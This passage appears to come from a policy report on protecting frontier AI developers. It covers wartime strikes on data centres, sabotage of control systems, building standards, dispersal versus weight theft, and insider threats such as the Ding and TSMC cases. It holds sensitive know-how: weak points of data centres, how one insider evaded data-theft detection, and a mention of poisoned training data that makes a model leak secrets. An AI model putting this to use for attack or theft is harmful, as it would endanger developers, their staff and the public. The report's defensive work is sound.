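Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a site built specifically for AI. The one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster in Abu Dhabi is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that showed a map of the site and described it as a potential target. There are no public reports of an attack on it.

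Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its AI data-centre plan, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of them said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single ten-square-mile campus. Officials were also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and more backup power and cooling. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost.

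### What the attackers wanted

Most of the sites struck served general cloud customers, and the two Yandex sites with AI supercomputers also ran everyday services. The strikes are therefore weak evidence that states will attack AI training specifically. They provide no evidence about the risk of theft, because nobody has reported that either side sought model weights.

A state at war may have several motives for attacking a data centre. RUSI suggests three for Iran: to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to affect military capabilities or learn about them, and to disrupt daily life. It considers the military effect the least certain, since Iran very probably did not know what ran in the buildings. Ukraine described its attacks as a response in kind. According to Vesti.bg's *Украински дронове парализираха „руския Google“* (2026), it also wanted to hit infrastructure that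 earns revenue for the Russian war effort and to make Russia spend resources on repairs. All of these motives raise V in the formula for expected gain, and an attacker can achieve most of them without destroying any AI chips.

The risk to a developer's cluster depends partly on its landlord, its fellow tenants and its neighbours. A developer that rents space from an American cloud company may share a building, or at least a provider, with military customers. Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. RUSI explains that a data centre that does both civilian and military work can be a lawful target if the military benefit of striking it exceeds the civilian harm. Attackers can rarely judge this, because cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where their work runs. Putting military work in separate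 buildings would make the legal position clearer, but it would protect the civilian sites only if an enemy knew about the separation and chose to respect it.

AI sites may become more attractive targets for an enemy as governments come to rely on them. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats uninterrupted computing as an American national security priority because federal agencies are building AI into their decisions.

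### Why these buildings are hard to defend

Data centres are large and immovable, and their parts depend on one another. The Council on Foreign Relations puts their historical average size at about 100,000 square feet, and frontier sites are much bigger. If the original Stargate campus were a perfect square, its fence would be nearly 13 miles long, and an attacker could choose any point along it or fly over it. Most sites are also above ground and hard to conceal. Yandex removed data centres from its own maps after the strikes, but the Ukrainians plainly knew the locations by then.

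Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so an attacker does not need to destroy the chips. A rack of AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. At 100 kilowatts, if the heat had nowhere to go, 100 litres of water in the rack's cooling loop would warm by about 14°C a minute. The servers would switch themselves off before they melted, but the training run would stop. In many large runs the chips work in step, so a failure in one hall can halt the others until engineers rearrange the work.

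Replacement is slow because builders need scarce parts in the right order. New chips can't run without a transformer, and large transformers are usually made to order and commonly take more than two years to arrive. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples loses about $140 million in value for every idle month, so a six-month repair like the one forecast for Yandex would cost about $840 million, not counting new equipment.

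### Power, water, telecoms and control systems

Saboteurs can also stop a data centre by attacking its power supply outside the fence. The drones that struck Vladimir damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. In some places, gunfire is enough to cut the power. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power.

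Generators cover short power failures better than long ones because they burn so much fuel. A diesel generator uses roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt site would need about six million litres a day, or 200 tanker loads. A developer that only trains models can save a great deal of money by going without full backup. It still needs enough stored power to write a checkpoint, keep the cooling running while the chips shut down, and operate the locks and alarms. A company that serves a model to hospitals or banks can't let its service stop, so it needs either more generators or a second site.

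Water is a similar problem where cooling relies on evaporation. Some larger data centres use up to five million gallons a day, according to the Modern War Institute. At that rate, one day's reserve would fill more than seven Olympic swimming pools. Closed cooling loops need far less water but usually use more electricity.

Telecoms matter most to companies that have moved their data far away. Ukraine sent government data abroad in 2022 to protect it from Russian missiles, and became completely dependent on contested network links (Atlantic Council, 2026). A training site can work without outside links for some time, but a site that answers users' questions cannot. Two cables from different companies give little protection if they run through the same trench, so the operator should ask for maps of the actual routes.

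Operational technology (OT) means the control systems that run power, cooling, doors and fire suppression. An intruder who controls them can do physical damage from another continent. Hackers showed this in December 2015, when they remotely opened circuit breakers on the Ukrainian grid and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Staff restored power by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand.

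The best evidence that a state prepares such access in advance concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies attribute to China. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, and the agencies assessed with high confidence that it was positioning itself on office networks to reach OT and disrupt it in a crisis or war. They named interference with the heating and air conditioning of server rooms as one possible result.

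China denies the accusation, and the agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's intention from the access they found, since the group had not caused a known blackout. The inference is plausible because a water company's control network contains little information that would justify five years of effort. Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen accounts and the victims' own administration tools, so a data-centre operator that searches only for malicious software would probably miss a similar intruder. Intruders could also get in through the operator's suppliers, because cooling and power companies often maintain their equipment over remote connections.

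The main defence is to separate the control systems from the office network and from the servers. A one-way link can send temperature readings out for monitoring without letting commands in. Suppliers' remote access should stay off until someone on site turns it on for a particular job. Simple devices that no computer can override, such as a thermostat that cuts the power at a fixed temperature, limit the damage if the separation fails. Staff should also practise running the pumps and breakers by hand. These measures slow maintenance and prevent some remote fine-tuning that saves electricity, but those losses are small compared with leaving the chips idle for a month.

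### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it helps to stop | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful siting | Attacks by forces within range, damage from strikes on neighbours | Remote sabotage, insiders | Dearer land or power, a later start |
| Dispersal | Loss of everything at once | A campaign against several sites, theft | Duplicate buildings and guards |
| Spare capacity | Long stoppages | The first hours or days | Equipment that stands idle |
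| Off-site copies | Permanent loss of data | Loss of computing time | Little money, but another place to guard |
| Physical hardening | Intruders, fragments, spreading fire | Heavy missiles, failure of outside supplies | High, especially in an existing building |
| Counter-drone systems | Small numbers of drones | Swarms, missiles | Equipment, trained crews, legal permission |
| Separated control systems | Remote sabotage | Insiders, bombs | Slower maintenance |
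| Agreed police and fire response | Avoidable damage after an attack | The attack itself | Staff time and exercises |

Siting comes first because the company can't change it later. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends involving security staff before the company buys land or signs a lease. They should ask who could reach the site with weapons, what is next to it, and how many separate power lines and cable routes serve it. The Stargate site, for example, is near an air base that hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war. The cost of protecting a bad location may cancel out the savings from cheap land.

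Copies and spare parts are usually the best value. Storing ten terabytes in a commercial cloud costs a few hundred dollars a month. If the developer sends a checkpoint off site once a day, a strike destroys half a day of training on average, worth about $2.3 million of the example cluster's time. With one copy a month, the average loss is $70 million. The copy has to be somewhere the same attack won't reach, and the developer must have tested that the copy can be restored, since the owner of the dating app could not restore its own.

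Suppose a spare transformer costs $5 million and would save a year of waiting for a replacement. If the whole cluster depends on it, the purchase pays off once the chance of needing it exceeds 0.3%. Spare chips are much harder to justify, because keeping a second cluster idle would double the cost. Developers would do better to reserve the right to interrupt less urgent work at another of their own sites.

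Hardening helps most against modest attacks. Thick walls between halls can confine a fire, and dampers can close the air intakes when they detect smoke, which would have helped at Sasovo if T-invariant's account is right. The servers must then shut down or switch to another form of cooling. Burying the halls protects the chips, but the cooling equipment remains at the surface to release heat, and so do the power lines and cable entrances. Brookings warns that hardening and air defence are expensive and may not work reliably against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply.

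Even a defence that stops 95% of drones will probably let through at least one of 20. If each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others, the probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones over 16 regions on the night of the Vladimir attack, but enough got through to close the data centre. Cost also favours the attacker. Common estimates put a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million, although guns and small interceptor drones are far cheaper.

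US law restricts what a private operator may do about drones. It treats them as aircraft, so a company that shoots one down may commit a federal crime, and jamming radio signals is also illegal. Congress has allowed certain federal agencies to use such measures and, since December 2025, trained state and local police under set conditions. A company can generally watch for drones with cameras and radar, but equipment that reads the signals between a drone and its pilot may break wiretapping law. Most operators can therefore only detect drones, give warnings and call for help. This response suits a lone drone photographing the site but is too slow for one carrying explosives. Even if operators could jam radio signals, that would not stop a drone that follows a stored route without a radio link.

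The police and fire service need a plan for the site before an emergency. At one of the UAE sites, firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the generators while they fought the fire. They did so with good reason, because live cables can kill a firefighter, but it made the backup power useless. A design that lets crews cut power to one hall at a time would keep the others running, provided that the crews know about it and have practised there. The plan should also cover who may let crews in and who decides when the building is safe to restart.

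None of these measures would have deterred the attacker in the earlier wartime example, whose strike had an expected gain of $245 million. To deter him, protection alone would have to reduce his chance of success from 50% to below 1%. If hardening cut that chance to 10% and quick recovery cut the value of success from $500 million to $50 million, his expected gain would fall to zero. A developer near a war zone should therefore spend on recovery as well as hardening.

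### Dispersal and theft

Every additional site makes it less likely that one disaster destroys everything, and more likely that somebody steals the model. With *n* independent sites, each with a chance *s* of being knocked out in a year and a chance *c* of losing its weights to a thief, the two risks are:

all sites lost = *s*^*n*

weights stolen somewhere = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

The table uses invented values of 10% for *s* and 2% for *c*. Its third column adds a 5% chance of a campaign that hits every site.

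| Sites with weights | All lost, independent attacks | All lost, with a possible campaign | Weights stolen from at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% | 9.6% |

After the second site, each extra one adds little protection against a determined enemy but increases the risk of theft. The third column is more realistic for a war. Iran hit two of AWS's three UAE zones on the same day, and Ukraine hit three of Yandex's five data centres within four days. Spreading sites farther apart protects them more than adding sites does, because two sites in different countries are less likely to face the same campaign than five in one country.

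A backup site does not have to hold weights in usable form, although the theft column is based on the assumption that every site does. It can store an encrypted checkpoint while the developer keeps the key elsewhere, divided between several people, so a thief who empties the building still cannot run the model. The developer then has to make sure that a disaster that destroys the cluster does not also destroy the key. Sites that train or serve the model have to decrypt the weights, so each needs the full set of guards, locks and trusted staff.

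Some governments require data to stay in one country, which can also make it harder to protect. RUSI notes that AWS told its customers to move their work out of the conflict area, which undercuts the argument that data is safest when it stays in one country. Russian military bloggers complained that their country's 2019 "sovereign internet" law makes it hard for companies such as Yandex to build backups abroad, according to Infobae.

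### What the SL5 draft asks of a building

Thiergart and colleagues base their physical requirements for Security Level 5 on American government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Any equipment with network access to the protected models must be inside a "Red Zone". Its walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure that openings for pipes, power and air do not break. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them. Sound insulation prevents eavesdropping. Radio shielding and conditioned power stop spies from reconstructing data from the faint signals that electronics give off. Wireless devices are banned. The systems that handle the weights also need shielded racks.

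People enter the zone through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Only staff with the highest of the draft's five clearances may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Fences and controlled areas around the zone should detect intruders before they reach it.

Sensors cover every entry point and the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are in approved locked containers, and within five if they are not. A running cluster cannot go into a locked container, so five minutes looks like the relevant limit, and the barriers beyond the first alarm have to delay an intruder for longer than that. If an intruder needs two minutes to cross the yard, one to force the door and four to open a rack, an alarm at the fence gives the guards seven minutes. An alarm on the rack gives them four at most, which is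 too short for a five-minute response.

Thiergart and colleagues include availability among their aims, which RAND's original levels left out. Their requirements for the building still deal mainly with intruders and eavesdroppers, and a shielded, windowless room may be as vulnerable to fire as any other. The requirements let a developer apply different parts of the government standards depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of insights. A developer worried about drones would have to add its own protection.

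The draft also requires each "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of the network where programs can access the weights, to be in a single building. Hardware restricts how fast data can leave it, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and they ask for ideas. The same limits would make off-site backups difficult. A developer at SL5 that wanted a daily copy elsewhere might have to send it by courier, with the key held separately, and would then face some of the dangers to cargo described earlier.

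Emergencies also conflict with access rules, because firefighters have no clearance and people could die while crews wait for two authorised escorts. One answer is to design the shutdown so that it protects the weights. When the power goes off, the unencrypted copy in the chips' memory disappears, and the copies on storage drives are already encrypted. Crews could then enter at once, and staff could check for missing or added equipment afterwards.

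### Building abroad

Shortages in the United States are the first argument for building data centres overseas. A Brookings project, funded in part by Google's charitable arm, lists slow grid connections, permits, scarce equipment and labour, and local opposition, which has led some American counties to halt new data centres. Other governments offer cheap energy, quick approval and money, and Gulf investors already finance several AI developers. Foreign users also get faster responses from sites near them. But Brookings adds that the United States still connects new data centres to power faster than most countries, so the shortage may not force much of the work abroad.

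Placing a data centre abroad creates risks besides physical attack. The host government can use its own laws to demand data or changes to a system, and may gain influence over the developer's country because moving a data centre is so expensive. Its intelligence services also have more opportunities on their own territory. Physical danger differs from these risks because no contract with the host can remove it. Modern War Institute argues that data centres inside large countries such as the United States and China have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks, though sabotage and cyberattacks remain possible there.

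Gulf governments had promoted the region to investors as safe. By October 2026, Iran's security chief was warning that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed, and insurance had become more expensive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. RUSI cautions against hasty conclusions, since the region still has cheap energy and capital.

Brookings therefore wants governments to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries. Training is the easiest to keep at home, because where it happens doesn't matter to users. Answering users' questions is the work usually considered for sites abroad, but a server that runs a model needs its weights, so the developer would be exporting its most valuable files along with the service. The developer could run only older or smaller models at exposed sites and send harder questions home. Those replies would be slower,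 but an extra tenth of a second matters little in most chatbot conversations.

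## Protect staff, and limit what any one of them can give away

Researchers, technicians and contractors enter the company's sites every day with its permission, so an attacker who persuades or forces one of them to help doesn't have to get past fences and guards. That person could reveal some algorithmic insights in a short conversation.

### How people become a route in

Payment is the most obvious way to get an employee's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group it with persuasion, because some people help because they are resentful, believe in a cause or want to do someone a favour. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for money, while Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba because of her political views. Higher pay might protect a company against someone like Hanssen, but not someone like Montes.

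Contractors may be cheaper to bribe than researchers. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid overseas customer-support workers to copy customer records that their jobs already let them access. The breach affected about 69,000 people and lasted more than four months.

Extortion often starts with a favour that seems harmless. The target then learns that it was a serious offence and that the person who asked for it will report him unless he does more. An attacker may also threaten the target's relatives, especially if they live in a country the attacker controls. Seduction is slower but can give a spy years of access to the target. Frontier AI researchers are a small community and meet at the same conferences, so a particular person is not hard to find.

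An intelligence service can also train its own agent and help him become a strong candidate for a sensitive job. This is expensive, but the service does not have to turn an honest employee, and colleagues will see no sudden change in his behaviour. The service can also put pressure on the employer through an investor or a large customer, who may ask for access that the company would refuse a stranger. A small supplier that earns half its income from that customer will find it hard to say no.

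Some people give secrets away without knowing it. Intelligence officers steer friendly conversations towards what they want to learn, a technique they call elicitation. Researchers are easy targets because they like discussing technical problems and may not know which details are secret. Former employees also have trouble telling which details are secret, since the techniques they learned in one job are part of the expertise that gets them the next.

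The most useful controls depend on the person's work:

| Role | What the person could give away | Most useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Insights, plans, results of failed experiments | Separated knowledge, exit rules |
| Administrator | Weights, checkpoints, other people's access | Two-person approval, independent logs |
| Data-centre technician or cleaner | Entry to a hall, a chance to plant a device | Escorts, searches |
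| Chip-plant engineer | Manufacturing methods, chip designs | Separated knowledge, limits on phones near screens |
| Freight or warehouse worker | The time, route and contents of a shipment | Late release of shipment details |

Unlike the complicit drivers described earlier, a freight worker can help thieves simply by telling them when the truck leaves.

### What 20 experts can show

RAND's July 2026 study of insights lists 44 attack vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues carried over 38 from the earlier work on model weights and added six. Two of the new ones are elicitation and former employees. Three involve watching or listening from outside a building, from inside it or over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoned training data that causes a model to leak secrets later.

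Twenty experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible for each of the five attacker classes, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. Attacks that exploit people or other weaknesses in staff and procedures scored as highly feasible for all five classes, including an amateur with $1,000. The amateur's score better fits simple methods, such as tricking an employee or talking to a former one, and doesn't mean that an amateur could plant a trained candidate, which the study calls costly.

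A high score shows that the experts agreed an attack was feasible, not that it is common or likely to succeed. If all 20 thought an attack was barely feasible, it would score 5. The small panel also makes the scores imprecise. If the scale runs evenly from 1 for no votes to 5 for all of them, 16 yes votes would give a score of 4.2. Even if the panel were a random sample, the true figure for all experts could plausibly lie between 3.3 and 4.7. The real uncertainty is greater because RAND invited the participants instead of drawing them at random. Three specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. The published appendices contain no table of scores, so outsiders cannot check how the experts voted.

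A panel like this is much better at finding routes than at ranking them. If one former intelligence officer has seen a method work, that is enough to add it to the list. A planner has to look at real cases to learn how often people use these routes.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for its supercomputing data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential files about their chips and systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He allegedly copied the material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which got past Google's software for detecting data theft. The Wire China reports that he had kept extensive notes in the same application since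 his first day, so using it would not have looked unusual.

About three weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese technology company emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China while still working for Google. In December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment describes guards, cameras at most entrances and badge checks, but the badge reader did not record who was holding the card.

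Google instead found out after learning in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Staff then checked the camera footage and saw the colleague with Ding's badge. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and more than seven since the last.

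In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because too little evidence showed that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, although he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

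The case therefore proves theft by an insider, but not that a foreign state ran the operation or that a competitor benefited. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In October the United States nevertheless sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

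Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. Someone who hopes to found a company worth many millions may accept the risk of such a sentence, so a developer should not count on the courts to deter its staff.

### The TSMC engineers

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre manufacturing process, its most advanced at the time. According to the prosecutors, an engineer named Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chipmaking machines. From late 2023 to the first half of 2025, he allegedly asked two former colleagues for confidential information and photographed and copied it. The prosecutors said he wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching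 machines so that TSMC would choose them for mass production.

TSMC said it found the leak when routine monitoring detected unauthorised activity. Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee and said it had found no evidence that the information had gone to third parties. In December 2025 prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary as well.

The alleged route combined several of those described above, with a former employee using old friendships to reach serving staff. The suspected beneficiary was a trusted supplier from a friendly country. A security team that looked only for contacts with hostile governments could easily have missed it.

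### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea sends thousands of IT workers to earn money abroad under false identities, mostly through remote jobs. An accomplice in the United States receives the employer's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the foreign worker can control it and appear to be in the country. Christina Chapman, an accomplice in Arizona, received a sentence of eight and a half years in July 2025. According to the US Justice Department, her scheme ran for three years, used 68 stolen identities and placed workers at 309 American companies. Agents found more than 90 laptops in her home.

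Most of these workers want wages, but some also take data. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a scheme in which someone overseas accessed files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The intrusion lasted about ten weeks in early 2024, and the files included export-controlled technical data.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff in computer security, reported that in 2024 it hired an impostor as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because the applicant had stolen a real person's identity. As soon as the work laptop arrived, someone began loading malicious software onto it. Security software raised an alarm, and KnowBe4 isolated the machine within about half an hour. An impostor who simply did the job would not have triggered that alarm.

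All of these cases came to light because somebody noticed something or the police investigated. The most skilful spies may never appear in court records, so the cases show which methods have worked but not how common they are.

### Violence and threats

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI said nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man soon afterwards at the company's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying an anti-AI document listing the names and supposed addresses of people who ran or financed AI companies. Nothing in these accusations suggests that he wanted weights or insights.

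The attack shows that the risk is real, but it gives little evidence of how often such violence will occur. The formula for expected gain also works poorly for an attacker who expects to be caught and doesn't care, so protection has to lower his chance of reaching his target.

Full-time bodyguards are far too expensive for most staff. Meta has spent more than $20 million a year on security for Mark Zuckerberg and his family. At that price, protecting 100 researchers would cost $2 billion a year. For a tiny fraction of that, a developer can remove home addresses from public databases, install alarms and give everyone a number to call about threats. It can reserve guards for people who are well known or have received a specific threat. Developers should also protect staff at conferences, where an attacker knows in advance when and where they will appear.

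### Checking who people are

KnowBe4's experience shows why an employer needs to check that the applicant is the person in the records, not just that the records are clean. Staff should meet each applicant in person at least once and compare their face with an original identity document. The company should hand over the laptop at the same meeting instead of posting it. If this costs $2,000 per person in travel and time, checking 500 new employees a year would cost $1 million. Contractors need the same check, because an agency may have hired them entirely by video.

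Vetting looks for reasons a genuine person might betray the company, such as large debts or an undisclosed second job. Checks at hiring would not have found Ding's Chinese companies, because he became involved with them about three years after he joined Google. Staff with sensitive access should therefore declare outside work every year, and the company should check some declarations. A search of business registers and conference programmes might have revealed Ding's other job before the Beijing event.

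Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce screening of new staff at level 3 of their scale for insights, whose levels match RAND's attacker classes. At level 4, employees with the most sensitive access also report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Level 5 requires government clearance or an equivalent, work only on secure premises, and possibly living quarters on site. A company can't grant government clearance, and building a cleared workforce takes years.

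The draft SL5 standard also relies on clearances. It requires two people with the highest clearance to be in the Red Zone around the protected models at all times. Covering both posts for all 168 hours of the week takes at least nine full-time staff per zone, each working 40 hours, and more once they take holidays. Attackers would have reason to recruit any of them, so the clearance cannot replace limits on what each person can do alone.

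### Separating knowledge between teams

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets between groups so that each person knows only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting insights. They give the example of an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, who chooses the training data, needs to know how that choice affects the new method.

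Without any separation, a colleague answers Dr Chen by posting the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the training team, which sends a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe. At level 3, the two teams have code names and separate confidentiality agreements, and software records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between them. At level 4, two members of the training team must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy. At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the method. An administrator passes on her request, and two people carry the answer between buildings on a storage device.

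In the earlier example, recruiting an insider had an expected gain of $160 million. If separation means that one recruit can supply only a quarter of the $1 billion prize, the expected gain falls to $10 million (0.2 × 250 − 10 − 0.3 × 100, in millions). The service could recruit a person in each of four teams, but it would have to pay for each recruitment and risk exposure each time.

This calculation assumes that the value divides evenly. But a single idea may be worth more than all the rest, and at least one person has to know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Separation works better for a long training recipe with many parts than for a trick that can be explained in two sentences.

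Badly drawn boundaries can also waste time, because two teams that can't see each other's failures may both spend months on the same dead end. A developer should start by restricting access to the few insights that a rival would value most, and leave ordinary engineering open. It should also consider how long each secret will last, since an insight that competitors will discover for themselves within weeks does not justify reorganising a research department.

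### Two-person approval

Some actions, such as copying weights or giving somebody new access, are too dangerous for one person to carry out alone. With two-person approval, the service in the example would need two recruits. If it has a 20% chance of success with each and the chances are independent, it succeeds 4% of the time. Recruitment now costs $20 million, so the expected gain in millions of dollars is 0.04 × 1,000 − 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −10.

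Two-person approval works only if the second person understands the request and is free to refuse it. Someone who approves 50 requests a day will soon stop reading them, and a junior employee may not dare to question his own manager. Approvers should therefore come from a different team than the requester, and the company should occasionally submit a false request to see whether they reject it. Two-person approval also doesn't stop staff from describing ideas in conversation, since they don't need permission to talk.

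### Monitoring staff

Monitoring can reveal an employee who copies far more than his colleagues or opens files unrelated to his work. It helped TSMC, but Ding allegedly evaded Google's system by changing the format of the files. A developer should therefore look for suspicious behaviour, such as months of uploads to a personal account, as well as for known documents.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because very few employees are spies. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 staff are stealing secrets. A system that catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest people will produce four correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags will be innocent. The company should treat an alert as a reason to ask questions, not as proof, and should keep the investigators separate from the employee's manager.

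Some checks are cheaper and less intrusive. Comparing badge records with the location of network logins might reveal that an employee's badge was scanned in California while he was logging in from Beijing. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend mandatory holidays and rotation of duties, because a replacement may notice what the usual person was hiding. They also suggest giving people slightly different versions of a secret, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. That can make colleagues distrust one another, and a researcher might base an experiment on a false version.

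### Travel and departure

Staff who travel take devices and knowledge to places where the company has little control. An employee can borrow a laptop with no confidential files and report any unusual approach when he returns. At higher levels, the company approves trips in advance or forbids some of them. A ban is a serious burden for a researcher who has parents abroad, and it may encourage him to hide the trip. A loaned laptop and a briefing are enough for most staff.

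When someone leaves, the company should end their access at once, collect its devices and explain which knowledge remains confidential. These steps would have come too late to stop Ding, who moved the files off Google's network long before he resigned and downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. An exit review should therefore cover at least the previous year of transfers.

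A paid notice period without access can protect an insight that loses its value quickly. Six months' leave for a researcher who earns $1 million a year costs $500,000, not counting the lost work. That might be reasonable for someone who knows the design of the next model, but it is wasteful for someone whose knowledge will soon appear in a published paper. Departing employees will still remember what they learned, so confidentiality agreements have to be specific enough for an honest person to follow.

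### A safe way to report an approach

Many attempts to recruit insiders fail because an employee reports them. In 2020, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered a worker at Tesla's Nevada factory up to $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The worker told Tesla, which told the FBI. The worker then met Kriuchkov again while agents listened, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty.

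A person who has already done something wrong is less likely to come forward. The extortion described earlier works because the target expects to lose his job, so the company should promise lenient treatment to anyone who reports an approach promptly, even if he made a mistake first. It can't promise immunity from prosecution, but it can provide a lawyer and help a threatened family. Staff also need a way to report that bypasses their managers, since a manager may be the person applying pressure. Contractors, cleaners and freight workers should be able to use it too. These measures cost very little, and they may be the only defence that works before anything has left the building.

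### Lost productivity

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about security measures that slow research down. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth them.

If 1,000 researchers each cost $1 million a year and new rules take one hour out of a 40-hour week, the developer loses roughly $25 million a year. If a successful theft would cost it $1 billion, the rules pay for themselves when they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than 2.5 percentage points. Salaries understate the loss if chips stand idle while people wait for permission, or if the best researchers leave for a competitor with looser rules. Level 2 measures cost so little that they pass this test easily. Whether the travel bans and isolated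 buildings of level 5 are worth their cost depends on how likely a top-priority state operation is and how long the secrets would stay valuable.

### Discrimination by national origin

Governments differ in how much pressure they can apply, which may tempt some employers to keep people from particular countries away from sensitive work. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and an employee with family there may be easier to threaten. Level 5 of RAND's scale would limit access to people within one national clearance system.

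Nationality is still a poor predictor of which employees will steal. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the monitoring example come from one country, and three of the five thieves are among them. A company that watched only this group would put 997 innocent people under suspicion and miss two thieves. Ding became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, before his first upload, so a rule that admitted permanent residents would have admitted him.

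American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a security clearance. Discrimination can also frighten staff, and frightened employees are less likely to report an approach. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of espionage prosecutions, in 2022 after several failed cases and complaints that it had made Chinese and Chinese American scientists afraid. The Tesla case shows how much a worker who shares the attacker's language can help. Developers should therefore base access on the job and on specific circumstances, such as an undeclared business or a threat to a relative, and apply the same rules to everyone.

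### Whistleblowing

Secrecy and monitoring can also hide misconduct. An employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous. Employees who do realise may fear that the company will treat them as spies if they collect evidence. Executives can also misuse a security programme to find critics. These problems are particularly serious for frontier AI, because outsiders depend on staff to learn about risks that a developer has not disclosed.

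Revealing a danger to a regulator is different from giving a training method to a competitor. American federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. RAND's scale includes whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards.

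These protections work only if employees know about them and the people receiving a report can understand it. In a company that strictly compartmentalises information, at least one independent reviewer needs access to several compartments, which gives attackers another valuable person to recruit. That risk is worth accepting if the reviewer follows the same two-person rules as everyone else when handling weights. The security team should not be able to find out who sent an anonymous report, because staff who distrust the official channel may take their evidence to a journalist, along with secrets that a regulator would have kept confidential.

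## Compare the supply-chain routes with direct attacks on clusters and weights

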